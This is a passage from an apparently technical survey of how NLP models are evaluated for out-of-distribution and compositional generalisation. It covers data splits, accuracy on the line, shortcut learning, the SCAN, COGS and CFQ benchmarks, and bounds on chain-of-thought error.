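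Gorman and Bedrick examined part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on. These were usually tested on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, with the same sections always reserved for testing. Gorman and Bedrick retrained six taggers on this standard split and on 20 random ones. The Stanford tagger was significantly better than the LAPOS tagger on the standard split, at 97.35% against 97.22%, but on only one of the random splits. On a newer version of the data, in which a single annotator had relabelled a large part of the articles, the Stanford tagger was never significantly better and did worse on 14 of the 20 random splits. Gorman and Bedrick recommended comparing systems on several random splits, with a correction for the number of comparisons.

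Scores on the random splits were slightly higher than on the standard one. Gorman and Bedrick attribute this to splitting by sentence. In the standard split, "asbestos" appears 15 times in one training document and only once in the test data. Random splitting spreads the sentences of such a document across the training and test data, so the model is tested on vocabulary it learned in training.

Søgaard and colleagues argued that random splits overestimate how well models perform on new data. For seven tasks, they compared random splits with new samples from similar sources, such as later headlines from the same news data. The random splits overestimated performance on the new samples in all seven. Even deliberately difficult splits often overestimated it. Length-based splits did so in five tasks and adversarial splits in four.

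The largest difference was in detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. BERT made 81% fewer errors than guessing would on random splits, 71% fewer on adversarial splits and 45% fewer on sentences from new books. The choice of test also changed which of two versions of a part-of-speech tagger scored higher. Removing the final layer, which takes neighbouring tags into account, lowered the tagger's score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on new articles from 0.927 to 0.930.

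New samples are also subject to the confounds described above. Søgaard and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of guessing, but their main comparison includes no models trained on target data. They concede that differences between annotators could explain the result for part-of-speech tagging, though not for the other tasks. They recommend using several independent test sets, or several biased splits when new data are unavailable.

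People disagree about how to split the data partly because they want to know different things. Repeated random splits can show whether one system reliably beats another on text from the same pool, but not on text from elsewhere. Szymański and Gorman (2020) extended the repeated-split approach to several datasets and estimated the probability that one system is better than another or that they are practically equivalent. Their estimate still depends on the datasets being representative. *PMB5* (2024), a dataset for turning text into formal representations of meaning, follows Søgaard and colleagues by offering a standard test set and two biased challenge sets. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that the split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

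### Leaving out whole datasets

Random splitting is particularly misleading when a benchmark combines many datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied classifiers that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 18 datasets totalling 105,000 prompts. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier could therefore get many answers right by recognising a dataset's format, for example by learning that anything resembling an office email is harmless.

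With random splits, a simple classifier that used the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.996. Fomin then tested it on each dataset in turn after training it on the others, and the AUC fell to 0.912. The share of pairs in which the classifier ranked a malicious prompt below a harmless one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For the six datasets with their own test sets, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 points.

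A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy, so the information needed for this shortcut was available. But the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. Leaving out a dataset may also remove the only training examples of a particular kind of attack. The 0.912 also combines scores from many separately trained classifiers, and if their scales don't match, that alone can lower the AUC. Still, a test of performance on new sources has to keep whole sources out of training, as with the authors in the first section.

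### Related test items and model rankings

A benchmark's average score also depends on which items it contains. As the first section described, several questions about one passage provide less information than the same number of independent questions. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for less obvious relations between items. They recorded how between 8 and 14 language models did on each item of four benchmarks, including ANLI and the commonsense test HellaSwag. They then shuffled each model's results among the items, which kept its average score the same. On all four benchmarks, the original results showed more similarity between items than the shuffled ones, though not by every measure.

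This test alone does not prove that the items depend on one another, because independently chosen items would give the same result if some were harder than others. Most models would fail on the harder ones. ANLI provides more specific evidence. When people gave similar explanations for a model's failures on two items, such as that it could not add, the models' results on those items also tended to be similar. A test with many items that require addition therefore penalises a model repeatedly for the same weakness.

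Ailem and colleagues next varied the weight of each item. When they grouped items with similar results and weighted them by group, some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. Across 100,000 sets of random weights, a model's accuracy varied by up to 10 points on three of the benchmarks, and the top two models on ANLI swapped places about half the time.

The variation under random weights is about what chance would produce. Choosing weights in this way is a standard method for estimating chance error, known as the Bayesian bootstrap. With 1,200 items, the standard error of an accuracy is up to 1.4 points, and the extremes of 100,000 draws should be about four standard errors on either side of the average, a range of around 10 points. The ANLI result means that the test could not separate its top two models, which would be true even if all its items were independent.

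More items would reduce this chance error, but how much each kind of item should count depends on how the model will be used. On BOSS, the fine-tuned T5-large beats GPT-3.5 by 5.3 points on Amazon reviews and trails it by 18.4 points on tweets. For a company whose text is a mixture of the two, T5-large would be more accurate as long as tweets made up less than about 22% of it.

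## Does a higher in-distribution score predict a higher out-of-distribution score?

The model with the higher in-distribution (ID) score doesn't always have the higher out-of-distribution (OOD) score, as T5-large and GPT-3.5 show, but those two were trained on very different data. Among models trained on the same data, ID and OOD scores often rise together so regularly that one can be predicted closely from the other.

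### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared ID and OOD scores for more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. In each experiment, they trained many models on one dataset and plotted each model's OOD score against its ID score. One experiment used 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The OOD test was a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected in almost the same way. A straight line explained 99.5% of the variation in the OOD scores. In another experiment, where the OOD test was satellite images from later years, a straight line explained 98.4%.

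The line is straightest after a change of scale. The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, converts an accuracy into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale,

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b,

where a and b depend on the two datasets and hardly at all on the model. Training for longer, changing the size of the network or using anywhere from 1% to 80% of the training examples moved models along the line but not off it.

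The bound from the second section doesn't predict this pattern, since models could be scattered anywhere within its limit. Miller and colleagues describe a simple setting in which a line must appear. The inputs of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, and a linear classifier separates the two clouds with a flat boundary. Its probit accuracy is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. If a shift multiplies all these distances by α and the spread by γ, it multiplies every classifier's probit accuracy by α/γ, which is the slope of the line. The shift may also move the centres in a random direction, but this has little effect because, with thousands of input dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses.

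The argument requires the random direction to be unrelated to what the models learned. Miller and colleagues note that the argument fails if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. It should also fail if a shortcut reverses after the shift, because this changes a feature the models rely on.

Some real shifts also did not follow the linear trend. On Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95%. Similarly, in language, the 100 BERT runs scored almost the same on MNLI but very differently on HANS.

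### Effective robustness

If better ID accuracy usually brings better OOD accuracy, a new training method can raise both without making the model any less sensitive to the shift. Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues formalised in 2020, measures what is left after allowing for ID accuracy:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b).

The subtracted term is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts. Researchers fit a and b to ordinary models, trained without any special method for robustness. Suppose that a = 1 and b = −0.5. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

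| Model | ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | OOD gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 84.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 | 0 |
| Larger model | 93.3% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 9.2 | 0 |
| Small model with a new training method | 84.1% | 69.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 | 5.9 |

The larger model and the new method reduce the OOD gap by about the same amount, but only the new method adds effective robustness. The larger model is still the better choice because it is more accurate on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

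A model's effective robustness can rise when the model gets worse. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses lifts the model above the line. If the larger model in the table guessed on half the items in a two-class task, its ID accuracy would fall to 71.7% and its OOD accuracy to 67.1%. The line predicts an OOD accuracy of 52.9% at that ID accuracy, so the model's effective robustness would be 14.2 points. Papers should therefore report effective robustness together with both accuracies.

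In these experiments, pretraining on other data sometimes moved models off the line. Image models pretrained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, did better on both ID and OOD data after fine-tuning. They stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but followed a different line on photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. Miller and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from ImageNet to cope with varied camera angles, which would help with new cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

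### Three patterns in language tasks

Yuan and colleagues looked for the same relationship in the five BOSS tasks by varying the model's size and the number of training steps, training examples and trainable parameters.

The most common pattern was a straight line, which appeared for sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and most of the toxicity tests. The scores were plotted without the probit transform. The lines rose by less than one OOD point per ID point, so the gap between ID and OOD scores grew as models improved.

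In reading comprehension, as scores on SQuAD rose, scores on AdversarialQA rose slowly at first and then, after a turning point, much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts that help mainly on SQuAD, and learn more of the actual task later in training.

Results for natural language inference mostly formed a V shape. As accuracy on MNLI rose, accuracy on ANLI first fell and then recovered. Yuan and colleagues borrow an explanation from research on language models whose scores fall and then rise with size. On this account, the data contain an easier "distractor task" alongside the true one, such as checking whether the two sentences share words. Models of medium ability get better at the distractor task, which lowers their accuracy on ANLI, and stronger models learn to ignore it. The explanation fits BERT's results on HANS, but the evidence is weak. The whole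 V lies between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, so none of these models had learned to do ANLI well.

One pair of datasets fitted none of the patterns. As accuracy on Civil Comments rose, accuracy on AdvCivil, its perturbed version, fell steadily. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the models relied increasingly on shortcuts that the perturbations removed. Their results for prompted models suggest label shift as another possible cause. T0-3B, prompted without examples, scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, prompted with examples, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. These scores would make sense if about 10% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil were toxic, and T0-3B labelled nearly everything toxic while LLaMA-7B labelled almost nothing toxic. Any model that became less likely to answer "toxic" would then gain accuracy on Civil Comments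 and lose it on AdvCivil, even if it used no shortcuts.

### Do the benchmarks penalise shortcuts?

A rising line doesn't show that models avoid shortcuts. In the worked example from the second section, the shortcut rule scores 95% on the training distribution and the meaning-based rule scores 85%. If the shortcut agreed with the label on 90% of the new pairs instead of 20%, the shortcut rule would score 90% on them and the meaning-based rule 85%, so the model with the higher ID score would also have the higher OOD score. The ranking reverses only if the shortcut's agreement with the label falls below 85%. At 20% agreement, each point of ID accuracy that a model gains by following the shortcut more often lowers its OOD accuracy by 6.5 points.

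In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line, so they argue that these datasets are misspecified as tests of robustness to shortcuts. This could also explain why ordinary ERM often does best on them, since methods designed to remove shortcuts help little when the shortcuts still work.

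Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it, and the model used the tube as a shortcut. It could do well at other hospitals whose X-rays came mostly from treated patients and still miss undiagnosed patients. According to the article, the researchers also found shortcuts to be a concern in the text of Civil Comments.

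*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared reading comprehension models' OOD scores with their reliance on shortcuts that earlier research had documented. The OOD datasets differed greatly in how well they revealed this reliance, and some did much worse than a simple ID test. One reason was that the ID and OOD datasets shared shortcuts, so a model could use the same shortcuts to score well on data from a new source.

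However, a benchmark can lack a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores without testing for shortcuts. Label shift can disrupt the relationship, and so can errors in the training labels. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the answer, can be enough to make the relationship negative, so that higher in-distribution scores go with lower out-of-distribution scores. To fit a wrong label, a model has to rely on some feature of the input, and a later shift may change that feature.

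### Failures hidden in an average

OOD accuracy can closely track ID accuracy across a whole dataset even when many of its examples don't follow that trend. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such examples with a method called OODSelect. They recorded which models answered which OOD examples correctly, then used the method to look for a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest correlation with ID accuracy. They checked each subset on models that the search had not used.

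| OOD data | Number of models | Number of examples | Largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (text) | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 |

The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays, but −0.60 on the 55,000 that OODSelect picked. The correlation stayed positive on randomly chosen subsets. It was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so OODSelect was not simply collecting difficult cases. The negative correlation on chest X-rays was weaker but still present when one type of network was used to select the images and another to test the result.

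The result shows that a strong positive correlation on the full dataset is compatible with a negative one on a large part of it. It doesn't show that better models do worse on half of all comments, because only the average over the subset has to fall as ID accuracy rises. That could happen if better models did worse on some of these comments and ID accuracy made no difference to the rest. Some of the comments on which better models do worse may have wrong labels, which a better model is less likely to reproduce. The final check used new models but the same comments, so it doesn't show that the pattern would hold for new comments.

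Miller and colleagues had already accepted that not all shifts produce a linear relationship between ID and OOD scores, and advised against working only on ID performance. They argue that the relationship is still useful in practice because several natural shifts show it, and similar shifts probably will too. A user who expects such a shift can choose the model with the best ID score, and a researcher who claims to have improved robustness can use the line as the baseline to beat.

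This is a good argument for choosing a model by its average accuracy. If a shortcut still works on next year's data, using it will raise next year's average. But the average can rise while accuracy falls for some groups, and the next shift may be of a different kind. A line on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to use where a particular shortcut would be harmful. Showing that it is safe requires a test in which the shortcut fails.

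### From one corpus to another

Prompted models complicate the comparison because they may not have trained on either dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested models that link images with text, without fine-tuning them. Models that were more accurate on the ID data tended to be more accurate even on the examples OODSelect chose, with correlations of at least 0.62. The researchers warn against interpreting this as robustness. Both sets may have been OOD for these models or, if the public datasets were in their training data, both may have been ID.

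For a pretrained language model, researchers can instead compare the loss on one collection of text with the loss on another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, did this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. On question-answering tests, they measured the loss on the correct answer, given the question. The two losses generally followed a curve known as a shifted power law:

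L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

L_x and L_y are the model's losses on the two datasets. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses this kind of model could reach on them after training on its corpus. K and κ set the curve's steepness and shape. For example, if K = 1.5, κ = 1, E_x = 2 and E_y = 3, reducing L_x from 3.0 to 2.6 reduces L_y from 4.5 to 3.9.

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time to see what shifted the curve. Model size, the length of text the model reads at once and the optimisation settings had almost no effect. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, had a small effect. Changing the pretraining corpus shifted the curve substantially. The table compares Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture. Each model had about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens.

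| Pretraining corpus | Model | Average loss on held-out text from five corpora | Average loss on five question-answering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average loss on held-out text, but their losses on the tests differed by 0.74. Most of this difference came from the FineWeb-Edu model doing better on MMLU, a set of exam questions and the test that most resembles educational text. The C4 model did slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense, so FineWeb-Edu didn't improve generalisation on every test.

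Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers who want better results on later tasks should concentrate on the pretraining data, and can choose the architecture for efficiency. This matches the image experiments, where new pretraining data sometimes moved models to a different line and more data of the same kind did not. The models they trained were tiny compared with the leading models of 2026, and the study didn't cover SFT or RL, which can change a model's behaviour substantially. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee more correct answers, because a model can give the correct answer a higher probability than before and still rank a wrong answer above it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Mamba's loss followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

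### Estimating accuracy without labels

Fitting any of these relationships requires labelled data from the new distribution to measure the accuracy of the models used in the fit. A company that has just received 10,000 messages of a new kind may have no labels for them. Several methods are designed to estimate a model's accuracy from its outputs alone.

One method for estimating OOD accuracy, average thresholded confidence (ATC), starts with labelled ID data. If the model is right on 90% of these examples, ATC finds the confidence level that 90% of them exceed. If 78% of the new examples exceed that level, the estimated OOD accuracy is 78%. Another method uses the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. When models' OOD accuracy plotted against their ID accuracy falls on a line, OOD agreement plotted against ID agreement often falls on nearly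 the same line. Researchers can then estimate the line's slope and intercept from agreement and use them to predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting out-of-distribution (OOD) performance on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Most ranked performance well when the shift was an artificial corruption, such as noise added to photographs, but generally failed on natural shifts. Only two of the datasets, Amazon reviews and Civil Comments, contained text.

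Results on a single dataset can look much better. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating accuracy from the model's raw scores for each class, before they are converted into probabilities. On two versions of the Amazon review shift, its better variant was off by an average of 1.0 and 1.2 points, compared with 5.9 and 5.8 for ATC. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, however, the same variant was off by 4.2 points and ATC by 2.3. These errors should also be compared with the error of the simplest estimate, which is that accuracy hasn't changed. If a shift lowers accuracy by only one point, that estimate is off by one point too.

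None of these methods can detect a pure concept shift without labels, and shortcuts can cause errors that are nearly as bad. In the worked example, the confidence that the best model learns in training is 99% when its two features agree and 77% when they conflict. On the new pairs, its confidence averages 83% but its accuracy is only 20%. Comparing it with other models would not help if they had learned the same shortcut, since they would agree with it. Labelling 100 of the new pairs would be enough to expose the problem, even with a margin of error of 13.6 points.

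## Can language models recombine known parts in new ways?

Most of the shifts discussed so far introduce new kinds of text. A test can also combine familiar parts in new ways. Doing well on such a test requires compositional generalisation, one of the six types of generalisation that Hupkes and colleagues distinguish. For example, a person who learns the invented verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice".

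Such a test involves a covariate shift, because the new combinations are outside the support of the training data even though each part appears in it. Generalising to them therefore requires assuming that the rules for combining parts don't change.

### SCAN and the word "jump"

SCAN is a set of 20,910 navigation commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions it stands for. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) trained recurrent networks on SCAN from scratch. These networks read a sentence one word at a time and were the main approach to machine translation when the paper appeared.

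| Training commands | Test commands | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and other actions in all combinations | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and other actions in all combinations | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The networks reached about 93% accuracy when trained on a random 4% of the commands and tested on the rest. But they failed on "jump twice" after training on "jump", "walk" and "walk twice".

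"Turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, also appeared in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only in the answer to "jump". The training data therefore contained no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, and the network's internal representation of "jump" was unlike that of any other command. When the researchers added 8 combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3%. Adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

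Even when the networks succeeded, they didn't seem to be following rules. One network that had nearly mastered "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". The length failures were partly due to producing the wrong number of actions. When the researchers forced the best network to produce the right number, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

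Lake and Baroni concede that these failures could be read as trivially confirming that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They reply that the size of the shift depends on how the learner represents the data. To a learner with the rule "to do x twice, do x and then do x again", the training and test commands look similar. The sine example in the second section illustrates the same point.

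### COGS and the trouble with notation

SCAN covers very little of English. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a test closer to ordinary language, in which a model translates sentences into logical forms that state who did what to whom. In one of its 21 cases, the training data contain "A hedgehog ate the cake" but no sentence with a hedgehog as the object. The test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". The model has to mark the hedgehog as the agent in the first sentence, eat.agent(x₂, x₁), and as the thing liked in the second, like.theme(x₂, x₄). The numbers are word positions, counted from zero.

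Small transformers and recurrent networks, trained from scratch on about 24,000 examples, scored 96–99% on held-out sentences similar to the training examples. On the new combinations they averaged 16–35%, and scores varied widely between runs that differed only in the random seed.

New structures were harder than familiar words in new places. For example, the training sentences nest clauses at most two deep, while the test sentences nest them three to twelve deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) explains that the hedgehog case only requires putting a word into a fixed template, while deeper nesting requires a template that the model has not seen in training.

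Some of the difficulty may come from the notation, however. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of the logical forms strongly affected scores, and concluded that this challenges the validity of COGS as a test of meaning. For example, a sentence with twelve nested phrases can need higher position numbers than any in the training data, so a model might understand the sentence and still fail to write the correct logical form.

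### How CFQ measures the novelty of a combination

SCAN and COGS hold out combinations that their designers chose by intuition. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) made this choice measurable. Its dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. A model must translate each question into a database query. A program generated every question from a set of rules and recorded which rules it used. The individual rules are the "atoms", and the ways of combining them are the "compounds".

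Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The atoms are the same in both sets, but the compounds differ. To measure such differences, the researchers use the divergence

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ^α · qᵢ^(1−α),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of item i in the training and test sets. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. For atoms α is 0.5. For compounds it is 0.1, which makes the measure depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. If one of two compounds makes up 90% of the test set and 10% of the training set, D is only 0.15. If the same compound is missing from the training set, D is 0.87.

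CFQ's main splits maximise compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Their compound divergence is about 0.70, compared with 0 for a random split. Splitting by query length gives a compound divergence of only 0.18 and a higher atom divergence (0.033), so it is a less pure test of recombination. The three architectures tested failed to generalise compositionally, and their accuracy fell as compound divergence rose, with a close correlation between the two. *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same correlation for architectures designed for compositional generalisation.

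### What later models and training data achieved

Some researchers responded to these failures by changing the network. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a recurrent network that processes word order separately from word meanings and did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. Convolutional networks also outperformed those networks, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that the convolutional networks' errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, which makes progress on it hard to interpret.

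More varied training data also help. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) trained each model on 100,000 examples, drawn from between 4% and 80% of SCAN's distinct commands. Models that saw fewer distinct commands did worse on new combinations, even though they saw each command more often. The models also tended to fail on combinations whose parts had overlapping internal representations. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) draws a related conclusion about variety from SCAN and COGS.

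These benchmarks are still in use. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), for example, compares SFT with RL on all three. But the benchmarks work best for models trained from scratch, because the researcher must know which combinations were in the training data. Hupkes and colleagues raise a further, conceptual problem, which is that SCAN maps commands to actions, whereas a language model's inputs and outputs are both text. They leave open how to test compositionality in language models.

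### Does chain of thought recombine steps or imitate examples?

With chain of thought, a model can handle a new combination of operations one step at a time, writing down the result of the first operation and then applying the second to it. Researchers disagree about whether models do this or only imitate chains like those in their training data.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that chain-of-thought reasoning is imitation. They trained models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew exactly what data each model had trained on. Each input is a short string of letters and two operations to apply to it. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL, F1 and F2, the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and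 CCYN as its answer.

| Test | Example of training pairs | Test pair | Chains entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pair | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| One new operation | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Only new operations | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

The last two rows are weak evidence about reasoning, because a person who had never learned what "F2" stands for would also score zero. In the second row, which is the real test of composition, the models wrote the correct intermediate step every time but almost never the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models copied the most similar chain from training. In this example, F1 had always followed F2, so "after F2, apply F1" fitted the training data as well as the intended rule did. This is an example of the underspecification described in the second section.

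The few correct answers were coincidences. For a string like ANAN, both operations give NANA, so a model that applies the wrong one still gets the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property. That is 0.006%, about the same as the models' score.

A model could also reach the right answer through a wrong chain of reasoning. Models trained only on F1 followed by F2 answered every F2-then-F1 question correctly but gave the wrong intermediate step. Their answers were still correct because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. The order does matter for F2 and a third operation that reverses the string, and accuracy on the swapped order of that pair was 0%.

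The models generalised just as poorly to new lengths. After training on four-letter strings, they scored 100% on four letters and 0% on two, three, five or six. They tended to add or drop letters until the chain matched the training length. Mixing lengths in training helped.

Small models trained on letter puzzles may not represent large ones. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by fine-tuning two pretrained models on the same task. On new pairs of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B got 8.52% of chains right and Qwen3-14B 0.01%. After training on two operations, both scored 0% when asked to apply one, and at most 0.26% when asked to apply three.

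They also changed the format by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question. With 5% noise, LLaMA3-8B fell from 100% to 32.3% and Qwen3-14B to 10.0%, and with 30% noise both were close to zero. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since no model can recover a letter deleted from the question.

So model size alone does not explain the failures, at least up to 14 billion parameters. But fine-tuning on a single narrow template can teach a model to follow that template. The experiments show the effects of such fine-tuning, and are weaker evidence about a broadly trained model that a user prompts without further fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their task lacks the richness of natural language.

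Their theory doesn't settle the question either. They prove that the test error is at most the training error plus 2B·Δ and a term for the finite sample. B is the largest possible loss, and Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any set of examples. If every test example uses a combination absent from training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. Since the loss can't exceed B anyway, this bound, like the one in the second section, doesn't narrow the range of possible test errors.

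### A bound built from single steps

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, get a more informative result by comparing the distributions one step at a time. Suppose a task takes T steps, and the model has practised each kind of step but never the whole sequence. At each step it reads the current state, meaning the text in front of it, and writes k more tokens. Then

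R_task ≤ (B · k / log 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T).

R_task is the expected loss on the final answer, Rᵢ is the expected loss on step i when the model starts from a correct state, and B is the largest possible loss on one token. The error on the unseen task is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its familiar steps, and the constant depends on the length of a step but not on the number of steps.

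The proof looks at the first mistake. If a chain goes wrong, some step is the first to go wrong, and until then everything the model has written is correct. That step therefore started from a familiar state, and Rᵢ applies to it. When the model picks a wrong token, it gave the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that token is at least log 2, and the average over the step's k tokens is at least (log 2)/k. The probability of a wrong step is therefore at most k/log 2 times its expected loss. Adding these probabilities and multiplying by B gives the bound. (Chains without a mistake fit within the same sum.)

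The idea is easier to see with error rates. If a model gets 1% of steps wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 steps is at most 20%. If the mistakes are independent, it is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

If the model never recovers from a mistake, about 18% of its chains end in a wrong answer, rising to 63% over 100 steps. The theorem shows that combining steps in a new way adds no error beyond that of the steps themselves, but those errors can still make long chains unreliable. Liang and colleagues also construct a task in which errors do build up in this way, so no general proof could eliminate the growth in error with T.

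The bound is loose as a numerical guarantee. The constant is about 330 with 50 tokens per step and a maximum loss of 4.6, the loss when a model gives the right token a probability of 1%.

The theorem's most important assumption is that each written state contains everything the next step needs. If a model writes down only the latest string and no longer has access to the remaining operations, it can't determine the next step, however well it performs each operation. The model must also have been trained on the same distribution of states that it will encounter in the full task. Otherwise, the bound gains a term for each step that measures how much the loss can differ between the two distributions. Finally, the theory assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token, and the theory covers training on example steps but not RL.

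### Testing the theorem

Liang and colleagues tested these ideas with Atom-Task, in which a model applies a chain of operations, such as reversing or duplicating, to a string of Greek letters. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on chains of different lengths, using about the same total number of training steps each time.

| Training chains | Does the model write its steps? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
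|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 1 step | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

A model trained on three-step chains could thus solve most nine-step tasks if it wrote out its steps, and almost none if it didn't.

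Another experiment closely resembles the "jump" test. The researchers left one operation out of all the longer training chains, so the model practised that operation only in isolation. On nine-step tasks, accuracy ranged from 66.7% when the missing operation was duplicating to 87.1% when it was reversing. Lake and Baroni's networks scored about 1% on the jump test. The comparison isn't exact, since Qwen3-4B had been pretrained and wrote out its steps.

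Liang and colleagues tested the assumption about states by removing the input and the list of remaining operations from the written steps. Average accuracy fell only slightly on three-step tasks, from 96.9% to 95.6%, but dropped from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step tasks.

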